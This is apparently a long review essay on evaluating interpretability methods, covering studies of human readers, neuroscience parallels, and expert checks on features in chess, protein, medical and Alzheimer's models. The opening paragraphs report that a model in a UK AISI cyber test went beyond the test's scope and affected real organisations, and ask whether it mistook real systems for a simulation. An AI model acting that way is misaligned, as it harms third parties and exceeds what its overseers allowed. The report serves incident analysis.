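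In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, this time deliberately giving the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published its assessment alongside an independent report, so readers do not have to rely on the developer's account alone.

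Transcripts can establish what a model did in these incidents, but Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to the decision. Investigators can test the influence of the situation by running the model again in a sealed copy of the environment with one detail changed. For instance, they could state clearly that the systems are real and see whether the model still attacks them. It is harder to establish what the model believed during the original run. The same record of commands might come from a model that mistook a real company's server for part of a simulation, or from one that suspected the truth and carried on, which is a more serious fault. A tool that reads activations could help to distinguish these cases, but the evidence from CHIVE suggests treating its output as a lead to follow up.

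### The case for basic research

Some researchers worry that the turn to practical tasks will discourage the most important work. In the comments on Nanda and colleagues' post, one critic argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. In the critic's view, Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small, practical improvements, and that people who believe such improvements can reduce the risks from AI should generally prefer them.

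Nanda and colleagues concede that the critics may be right about where the biggest breakthroughs come from. Their team disagrees about how much undirected research to do but agrees that part of the field should do it. They think the next researcher to choose a project should be more practical, because curiosity-driven work already attracts plenty of people. They recommend exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would show whether the idea is true and useful. The task can test understanding itself, because a researcher can use a theory of some behaviour to predict what the model will do next.

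That last suggestion removes much of the conflict. Basic research can be tested even if it has no immediate use, and a theory that makes no predictions has a problem whatever its purpose. But two weeks is a short time to find out whether a new idea about networks is good, and if researchers drop every idea that doesn't produce a quick result, they will tend to keep the ones that suit their existing tests. Nanda and colleagues allow more time when experiments are slow.

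Both sides can cite the success with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single vector achieved more than years of work on SAEs, and the researchers could use it without understanding much about the model. But subtracting a vector works only if the model represents the concept at least roughly as a direction in its activations. Basic research into when and why models do this would help people judge whether the same method will work on the next model.

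## Studies of human readers, and methods from cognitive science and neuroscience

An explanation that helps Claude predict another model's behaviour may be useless to a doctor or a regulator, so researchers need experiments with human readers to find out whether it helps people.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. *Application-grounded* evaluation gives explanations to the people who would use them and measures the results of their work, such as whether doctors make better diagnoses. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that anyone can do, such as picking the better of two explanations, predicting a model's output ("forward simulation"), or saying what must change in the input to get a different output. *Functionally grounded* evaluation scores explanations on a formal stand-in for quality,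 such as how few features they use, without involving people.

Their main advice is to match the evaluation to the claim, and to rely on a proxy measure only after experiments with people have validated it. For example, counting the active features in a sparse autoencoder measures how sparse it is. Anyone who claims that sparse features make a model easier to understand still has to test that with people.

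### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four randomised experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was just a weighted sum of facts about each apartment.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. Each of the other four had a model that used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and saw either the model's weights or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all four groups for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

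For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The distance between their guess and the prediction measures how well they could simulate the model, and the distance between their own estimate and the prediction measures how closely they followed it.

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with hidden weights, although most people would have done better by copying the model. They also rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, while their own estimates were not meaningfully more accurate. This is only weak evidence that an explanation can raise confidence without raising accuracy, because the effect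 was small, the researchers had not planned the analysis, and the difference was not significant when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

A more troubling result did recur with the last two apartments, which had one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced both far too high. People who could see the weights were shown this figure, yet they corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw only the prediction.

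The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model, and people who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Showing the weights therefore did harm only under some conditions, and the researchers could not have found those conditions by asking people whether they liked the explanation.

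### Heat maps of birds

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested explanations of image classifiers on 950 people, in 19 studies of 50 people each. Most of the pictures were of birds, which few participants could identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

The study compared four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps. ProtoPNet matches parts of a picture to similar patches from its training pictures, and ProtoTree uses such patches in a series of yes-or-no decisions. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

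| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Chose correctly from four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

When the model was wrong, which is when people most need explanations, the share of participants who picked the correct answer from four options fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

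In the bird study by Kim and colleagues, people could barely tell right from wrong predictions by looking at the explanations. With GradCAM, they believed the right ones only five percentage points more often. Kim and colleagues also conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions, even wrong ones. Their experiment cannot establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and participants may have tended to answer "correct" anyway. The researchers left out such a group because, with the species names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging. The 2026 study of models' self-explanations has a better design for measuring the effect of explanations, because it compared people's predictions with and without them.

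The study also gives a reason to distrust indirect measures of how useful an explanation is. Researchers often score a heat map by how well it covers the object in the picture, but Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between such scores and people's confidence in the prediction. Participants' ratings of their own understanding weren't reliable either, since the ratings fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after participants learned how they had done.

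*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test misrepresents methods like ProtoPNet. The test hides the numbers that show how strongly each patch matches, and sorts the patches by class, which many such models do not do. It also asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and these ratings vary a lot from person to person. These objections concern construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. The simplified version is not quite the method's explanation, but a full version that people can't take in also fails as an explanation for human readers.

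### How many parts a person can follow

The apartment model with eight visible weights was harder to simulate than any other version, including those with hidden weights. Yet people could consider its weights one at a time, because they add up. The parts of a neural network often interact, so the effect of one depends on the state of others.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can handle. For example, there is a two-way interaction if a drug works in older patients but not in younger ones, and a three-way interaction if that difference exists only among women. The researchers showed graphs of such interactions to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading them. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance with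 five-way interactions.

*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people get around the limit. They can split a task into steps and take them in turn, or they can "chunk", treating several things as one. A speedometer, for example, turns distance and time into a single number. But chunking makes the relations inside the chunk temporarily inaccessible. Someone who thinks only of the needle's position cannot work out how speed would change if the trip took longer.

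Wang and colleagues' explanation of how GPT-2 handles the Mary and John example uses both techniques. It groups 26 heads into a few types and describes their work as a short series of steps, which makes it easy to follow. But treating the "name movers" as one chunk leaves out the fact that other heads take over when those heads fail. To find this out, a reader has to look inside the chunks again, and 26 heads form 14,950 possible groups of four. Most of those groups probably don't interact in any important way, but a reader can't tell from the short explanation which ones do.

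The size of a circuit is therefore a poor guide to whether people can understand it. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* argues that the difficulty of problem-solving in general depends on how much a person must consider at once, not on the total number of variables. A circuit with six parts that all affect each other could be impossible to follow, while one with hundreds of parts could be quite easy if each step depended on only two or three earlier ones.

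Overloaded readers may also not notice what they have left out. The University of Queensland (2005), announcing Halford's study, reported that confidence fell along with performance, which is reassuring. But it also warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task and so make the wrong decision. Someone who studies a large circuit diagram may likewise remember a simple account that the diagram does not support. Researchers could check this by asking readers what happens when two groups of heads are removed together, and comparing their answers with the network's behaviour.

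### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels: the problem it solves and why (*computational*), the procedure it uses (*algorithmic*), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (*implementational*). *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) applies these levels to language models and reviews research on whether models can keep track of what other people believe.

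A standard test uses a story about a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". A character reads the label without looking inside. A model correctly answers "chocolate" when asked what she thinks is in the bag.

At the computational level, the model has solved the problem of saying what the character believes. At the algorithmic level, it might have kept a record of what she has seen, separate from the facts, or it might have used a shortcut, such as repeating any misleading label a story mentions. For a network, the implementational level covers the heads and layers involved, and ultimately the computer chips. Engineers understand the chips and the matrix multiplications very well, but they can't tell from that knowledge which of the two procedures the model uses.

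People can easily mistake a finding at one level for a finding at another. The right answer about the popcorn is evidence that the model can solve this problem, but people often take it as evidence that the model uses a procedure that represents beliefs. Ullman tested for such a procedure in 2023 by making the bag transparent. The character can now see the popcorn, so a model that tracks what she has seen should answer "popcorn", while one that repeats the label will still answer "chocolate". GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, passed many of the original tests but failed altered versions like this one.

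The failures also have more than one possible cause. Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. In those cases, the model may have been able to represent beliefs but lacked knowledge about transparent bags. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but the same problem of interpretation applies to any newer model.

The confusion can also start at the implementational level. If removing a head makes the model fail the popcorn test, a researcher may call it a "belief head", although it might only copy the word on the label. The training objective doesn't determine what procedure the model learned either, since it only describes the problem that training rewards the model for solving. Keller and Eisenmann are therefore right to reject the argument that a model trained to predict the next word can only be repeating memorised patterns.

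Cognitive scientists may have made a similar mistake about people. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) discuss the old argument that human minds must manipulate symbols, because people who understand "dogs chase cats" also understand "cats chase dogs". Neural networks now combine ideas in much the same way without built-in symbols. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbols are still useful for describing the problems minds solve, but that the ability to combine ideas is no longer good evidence about how minds solve them.

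### Tests designed for people

The popcorn test comes from research on children, and a test that is valid for children may not be valid for language models. GPT-4 was probably trained on psychology journals, which children have not read, so its high scores on published tests might have come from memory. In one study that Keller and Eisenmann review, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old does. This result makes memorised answers a less likely explanation.

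Griffiths and colleagues call for "species-fair" tests, which put people and machines on a roughly equal footing. They want tasks that differ enough from a model's training data, and they want researchers to compare error patterns and the uncertainty of answers as well as scores.

A fair comparison between people and models also requires judging their errors by the same standard. Most people get lost in a sentence like "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", but linguists usually blame limited memory and do not conclude that people lack the grammatical rule. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some of the failures of neural networks on long inputs may deserve the same leniency.

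### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer about how a brain works, so they have trouble checking their methods. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried some of those methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari games console as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

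Engineers can describe this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording also had a perfect record of every transistor's state, and no neuroscientist has a comparable record of a brain. They asked whether standard neuroscience analyses would lead towards the engineers' description.

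| Analysis | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed to start | These transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seemed strongly tuned to brightness | The examples in the paper have no direct role in brightness |
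| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Some real influences, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator, a store for results, does affect the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

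The first result is the easiest to misread. Donkey Kong won't start without certain transistors, but it would be absurd to call them "Donkey Kong transistors" just because the game fails without them. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they ablate an attention head on one kind of prompt and name the head after that kind of prompt. Testing the part on many other tasks offers some protection, because an adder, for example, should matter whenever the chip has to add.

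The six patterns resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder. Jonas and Kording matched some of them to meaningful signals, which might have counted as success in other research. But they had chosen six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and they showed the clearest matches. A component can be real and easy to interpret but still be a minor part of the explanation.

One objection is that a brain is very different from a processor. Evolution did not lay out the brain in tidy modules, and a brain can often compensate for damage that would stop a chip. Jonas and Kording accept this but point out that many of the differences should make the chip *easier* to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts. A better objection is that they used the methods naively. They agree that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they could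 have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, and that it would have helped to know in advance that they were looking for adders. Their result is much stronger evidence against running standard analyses and hoping that an explanation emerges than against experiments designed to test a specific hypothesis.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Even when researchers start with specific hypotheses, their conclusions can depend on how they analyse the data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky choices. All but one had published brain-imaging research. Each team had up to 100 days to decide whether the scans supported nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions.

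No two teams analysed the data in the same way. One hypothesis was supported by 84.3% of teams, three others by only 5.7% each, and the remaining five by between 21.4% and 37.1%. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with a maximum possible of half.

The teams' underlying maps of brain activity were often more alike than their conclusions. But applying the same threshold and region definitions to all the maps did not remove the disagreement, so it did not come only from that last step. Combining the maps statistically supported three hypotheses that most teams had rejected. If the combined result is right, a majority vote among the teams would have been wrong on all three.

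The experts also overestimated how many teams would find support for the hypotheses. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had researchers bet on the share of teams that would report support for each one. Bettors who had analysed the data themselves expected about 60% on average, but only one hypothesis had support from more than 38% of teams.

*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports the same problem with another kind of scan, which measures brain activity with light. The choice of analysis affected how reproducible the results were, as did data quality and the researchers' experience.

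Activations contain no scanner noise, so two teams that study the same network should at least start with identical data. They still have to choose prompts, a measure of the output, a threshold and the values to use in ablation. Geng and colleagues found that using zeros for ablation reversed many of their rankings of circuits. When a single team reports a single analysis, readers can't tell how much its conclusion depends on such choices.

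### Where the comparison with brains fails

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed separate groups because a person who has seen a model's weights cannot forget them. But researchers can reset a language model, ask it the same question a thousand times, and change one word or one activation while keeping everything else the same. Griffiths and colleagues note that intervening on internal representations in this way is impractical in humans. Researchers can also randomise a copy of the network to make a null model, which they cannot do with a human brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this method partly because it requires so few resources.

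Interpretability researchers should find it easier than neuroscientists to avoid a mistake called reverse inference. A neuroscientist makes this mistake by seeing activity in a brain region that other studies have linked to fear and concluding that the person is afraid, although the same region may be active in many other states. An interpretability researcher makes it by seeing a feature labelled "deception" and concluding that the model is deceiving someone. The neuroscientist may have no safe way to check, but the interpretability researcher can look for the feature in millions of harmless texts, then suppress it and see whether the supposed deception stops.

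But full access does not guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording could record and alter everything in their chip, yet their analyses did not reveal how it works. Findings about one network may also not apply to another, because language models can vary more than human brains do. They can differ in size, design and training data, so a result from GPT-2 needs to be tested again on any model that someone plans to use.

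## Checks by experts in the model's subject

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE trained on a model of intensive-care patients. One of its features combines two measures of blood acidity, total carbon dioxide and base excess, with a type of insulin. A language model labelled the feature "Severe Metabolic Acidosis". An interpretability researcher can work out when the feature is active and what removing it does, but it takes medical knowledge to see that the blood measures belong together and that the insulin is odd. Yeo and colleagues don't know whether the insulin is there because diabetic patients develop worse acidosis or because of an artefact in the training data.

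Specialists can test such a feature in several ways. They can compare it with labels already accepted in the field, which shows only whether it matches existing knowledge. They can use it to make predictions about new cases, which shows whether the pattern holds beyond the original data. In biology and medicine, they can also run laboratory experiments to learn whether the pattern reflects a real process or something incidental, such as how a clinic stored its samples.

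### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many familiar chess concepts can nevertheless be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

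AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so that any concepts they found would be ones it had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the search's preferred line of play with worse lines. If *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are a layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and a worse one, the concept is the vector *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that

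*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to the end of the line

The concept must therefore be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. As in an SAE, minimising ‖*v*‖₁ keeps most of the values in *v* at zero. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so the method also needs some way to exclude it.)

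Many of these vectors describe nothing useful, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then tested whether the remaining concepts were novel. They rebuilt each vector from a limited number of directions found in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number found in human games, and kept the concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

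The novelty filter is a reasonable proxy for what people know, but it only measures what they play. A grandmaster may understand an idea and avoid playing it because it looks bad.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

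| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bringing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and without that weakness White's queen sacrifice a few moves later would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. An advantage of testing with puzzles is that nobody needs to put the concept into words.

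All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, this mix of rises, ties and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but less certain than reported.

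The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible. There is some reason to worry, because professional Go players improved after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, although nobody had extracted concepts to teach them. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 10*, attribute this finding to a study by Shin and colleagues of 5.8 million professional moves.

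Schut and colleagues included the right control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Giving some grandmasters random positions to study would have shown whether the same is true of people. Without that control, the experiment is good evidence that top players can learn to predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

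### Protein features and known biology

Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists have labelled many of these sequences in Swiss-Prot, a curated database that records, for example, which part of a protein binds to another molecule. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of a model's features with these labels without assembling a panel of experts.

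*InterPLM* (2024) compares SAE features from a protein model with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. To match a concept, a feature must pick out something more specific than one type of amino acid. Features from randomised versions of the model matched none of the concepts, although hundreds were strongly associated with single amino acids. The comparison therefore distinguished the trained model from the randomised ones, which the labelling scores in the study by Heap and colleagues often failed to do.

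Features from larger models also match more of the labels. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs on a model with 3 billion parameters had features for 233 of 476 concepts, while SAEs on a model with 8 million parameters had features for only 72 or 95, depending on their design.

Most features match no label, and the lack of a match is hard to interpret. In *RumiFold* (2026), 13.7% of the features in one model matched a label, against 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. A missing annotation was counted as evidence that the protein lacks the property, so the true share may be higher. The remaining features could be noise or biology that nobody has recorded, and a specialist can sometimes tell which. The *InterPLM* researchers found a group of features with no Swiss-Prot match and identified it by hand as detecting glycosyltransferases, enzymes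 that attach sugars to other molecules.

These checks all measure agreement with existing knowledge. Agreement shows that a feature corresponds to something real in proteins, but not that the model uses the feature. *RumiFold* notes that it did not add or remove any features to test this. The evidence is also weaker if the labels helped to create the features. *ProtSAE* (2025) describes an SAE that uses annotations during training, so one would expect its features to match them.

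### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further with Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model developed by Prima Mente. Pleiades analyses fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

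Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the researchers expected methylation to dominate the classifier's decisions. Using probes, they could read both methylation and DNA fragment length from the model. But when they used gradients to estimate which SAE features mattered most to the classifier, they found that nine features accounted for most of its performance, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

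They tested this lead by building a much simpler classifier. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful across resampled versions of the data. They then tried the classifier on 25 people from an independent group.

| Information used | AUROC on the new group | 95% confidence interval |
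|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined classifier did no better than guessing on a set of Parkinson's patients (0.51), which suggests that it does not simply detect brain disease in general.

This is prediction on new data, which few interpretability findings in biology have achieved. But with only 25 people, the intervals overlap a good deal, so it is too early to say that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's better than methylation does. The test supports the claim that fragment length carries information about the disease, but not the claim that Pleiades relies on fragment length, which still rests mainly on gradients and correlations. A more direct test would alter the length information inside the model and see whether its predictions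 change.

Nobody has confirmed the biology in the laboratory. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease or only correlate with some other difference between the groups. Other descriptions are less careful. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, wrote that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that fragment patterns can serve as a new class of biomarker. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which seems premature for a pilot study.

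### What doctors thought of the labels

Yeo and colleagues asked four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, to rate 30 of the study's feature labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). The clinicians saw each feature's three main measurements, its association with death and up to ten example patients. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no label received a 1.

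But the clinicians often disagreed about which labels were good. Cohen's kappa, weighted so that larger disagreements count more, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs. Some disputes had a clear medical basis, such as one over the label "Cardiogenic Shock" when the measurements could not distinguish between types of shock. The researchers don't describe any deliberately wrong labels in the test, so a rating of 4 is hard to interpret.

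In a second test, the same clinicians compared two written explanations of the model's prediction for each of 50 patients. A language model wrote both, one from the SAE features and their labels and the other from a heat map made with integrated gradients. Without knowing which was which, the clinicians judged how well each explanation identified clinical concepts and how useful it would be. They then saw the source material and judged how faithfully each explanation described it, so this part was not blinded.

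| Question | Majority preferred SAE | Majority preferred heat map | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Usefulness | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, and these values are close to chance. Yeo and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ties, which one clinician declared in 45 of 50 faithfulness comparisons and another never declared. They note that when two clinicians both chose a side on the question about concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. But most of the clinicians preferred the SAE explanations in general, so they would have agreed about 64% of the time even if each had chosen SAE explanations just as often but for randomly selected patients. The panel preferred one style of explanation, but its ratings provide almost no evidence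 about which individual explanations were good.

The style depended heavily on the labels. Yeo and colleagues repeated the comparison without the labels, using a language model as the judge, and the SAE's lead on clinical concepts shrank from 33–15 to 24–23. When a language model first summarised the heat map as a set of clinical concepts, the judge preferred the heat map 39–11. The judge had agreed with the clinicians on individual patients no better than chance, so these scores are only a rough guide to what doctors would have preferred, but they suggest that much of the SAE's apparent advantage came from wording.

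Besides rating an explanation, experts can test it by using it to make predictions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features from a model that retrieves medical texts, and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Half of the passages activated the feature and half did not. The experts' pooled predictions were right for 27 of the 30 features. A vague description would have failed this test, even if it sounded sensible. But the researchers drew the features from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is weak evidence about typical features.

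*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applies SAE features to trading and sentiment analysis, where later prices can be used to test whether a feature was informative. But profit would not prove that the feature's label is right. A feature labelled "optimism about earnings" might make money because it detects a particular company's name, and an analyst who reads the texts that activate it would be well placed to notice this.

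### A blinded test with decoys

Researchers could combine the best parts of these designs into a stronger test. None of these teams proposed the full procedure described below.

Before anyone sees a rating, the researchers should write down how they will choose the features, what they will ask and what result would count as failure. They should sample features at random or across the full range of scores. They also need to decide how to treat ties, which made a big difference in the study by Yeo and colleagues.

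They should then mix in two kinds of decoy. The first is a feature from a null model, such as an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the network, labelled by the same method as the others. If experts approve these decoys as often as the real features, their approval is not evidence that the model has learned anything. The second is a real feature with another feature's label, which tests whether the label fits. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a version of this second test, ranking a feature's true description against four taken from other features. Guessing would give an average rank of 3.

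The experts should work separately, without knowing how many decoys there are or which method produced each label. *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers* (2026) describes a suitable format. Four pathologists independently classified 100 patches of tissue, half of which lacked the abnormality being studied, and recorded how confident they were and which visual details they had used. Those notes could show whether experts who gave the same answer had the same reason.

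Decoys also make it easier to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two doctors each approve 90% of the labels. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is only 0.11. Now suppose half of the items are decoys and each doctor approves half of all the items. Chance agreement falls to 50%, and the same 84% gives a κ of 0.68. A low kappa among labels that nearly everyone likes may therefore mean only that the test contained too few bad ones.

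A high kappa doesn't prove that the raters are right, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated explanations of 40 language-model features and reached a kappa of 0.83 on whether each was plausible. Four pathologists labelled real and generated tissue images for *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which rightly treats agreement as a sign of consistent interpretation and not as validation of the model. In a test with decoys, the most informative number is the difference between the ratings of real features and decoys.

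### Experts who see what they expect

The main weakness of expert review is that experts may reward explanations that match what they already believe. Decoys can catch experts who approve everything, but they don't help when experts reject a real feature because it is unfamiliar. Chess players asked to rate AlphaZero's bishop move might well have called it a waste of time, and Alzheimer's researchers might have preferred methylation to fragment length.

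Methods can also be designed, perhaps unintentionally, to please experts. Yeo and colleagues trained their SAE to group measurements from the same organ system, as a doctor would. Removing the parts of the design that organise features by organ system and time cut the share of features that fitted the organ grouping from 91.9% to 36.9%, but hardly changed the SAE's faithfulness scores. The organised features are easier for doctors to read, but that is no reason to think they describe the model better.

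If a model's most important concepts are unfamiliar, looking for familiar ones will draw attention to the wrong places. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which they credit with its superior play. The deeper layers may store the same concepts in a form their methods missed. But someone who kept only the features a chess coach recognised could end up with a good account of the early layers and a poor one of how the network chooses its moves.

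Experts can also make the opposite mistake, because someone who knows a lot about a subject can think of a reason for almost any pattern, as with the insulin in the acidosis feature. Asking experts to commit to predictions helps with both problems. A doctor who thinks the insulin reflects diabetes should expect the feature to be stronger in diabetic patients than in other patients with equally acidic blood, and the researchers can check this prediction on patients the doctor hasn't seen. The rating form should also let experts mark a feature as unfamiliar without marking it as wrong, so that researchers can test it with new data or in the laboratory.

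## Automated explanation and how to grade it

Four clinicians can rate 30 labels, but an SAE for just one of the 42 layers of Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) can have 131,000 features. At one feature a minute, a person would need more than a year of full-time work to label that layer. Language models can do the job much more cheaply. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on which model wrote the labels, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Nobody can check that many labels by hand either, so language models usually grade them too.

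### Predicting activations from a label

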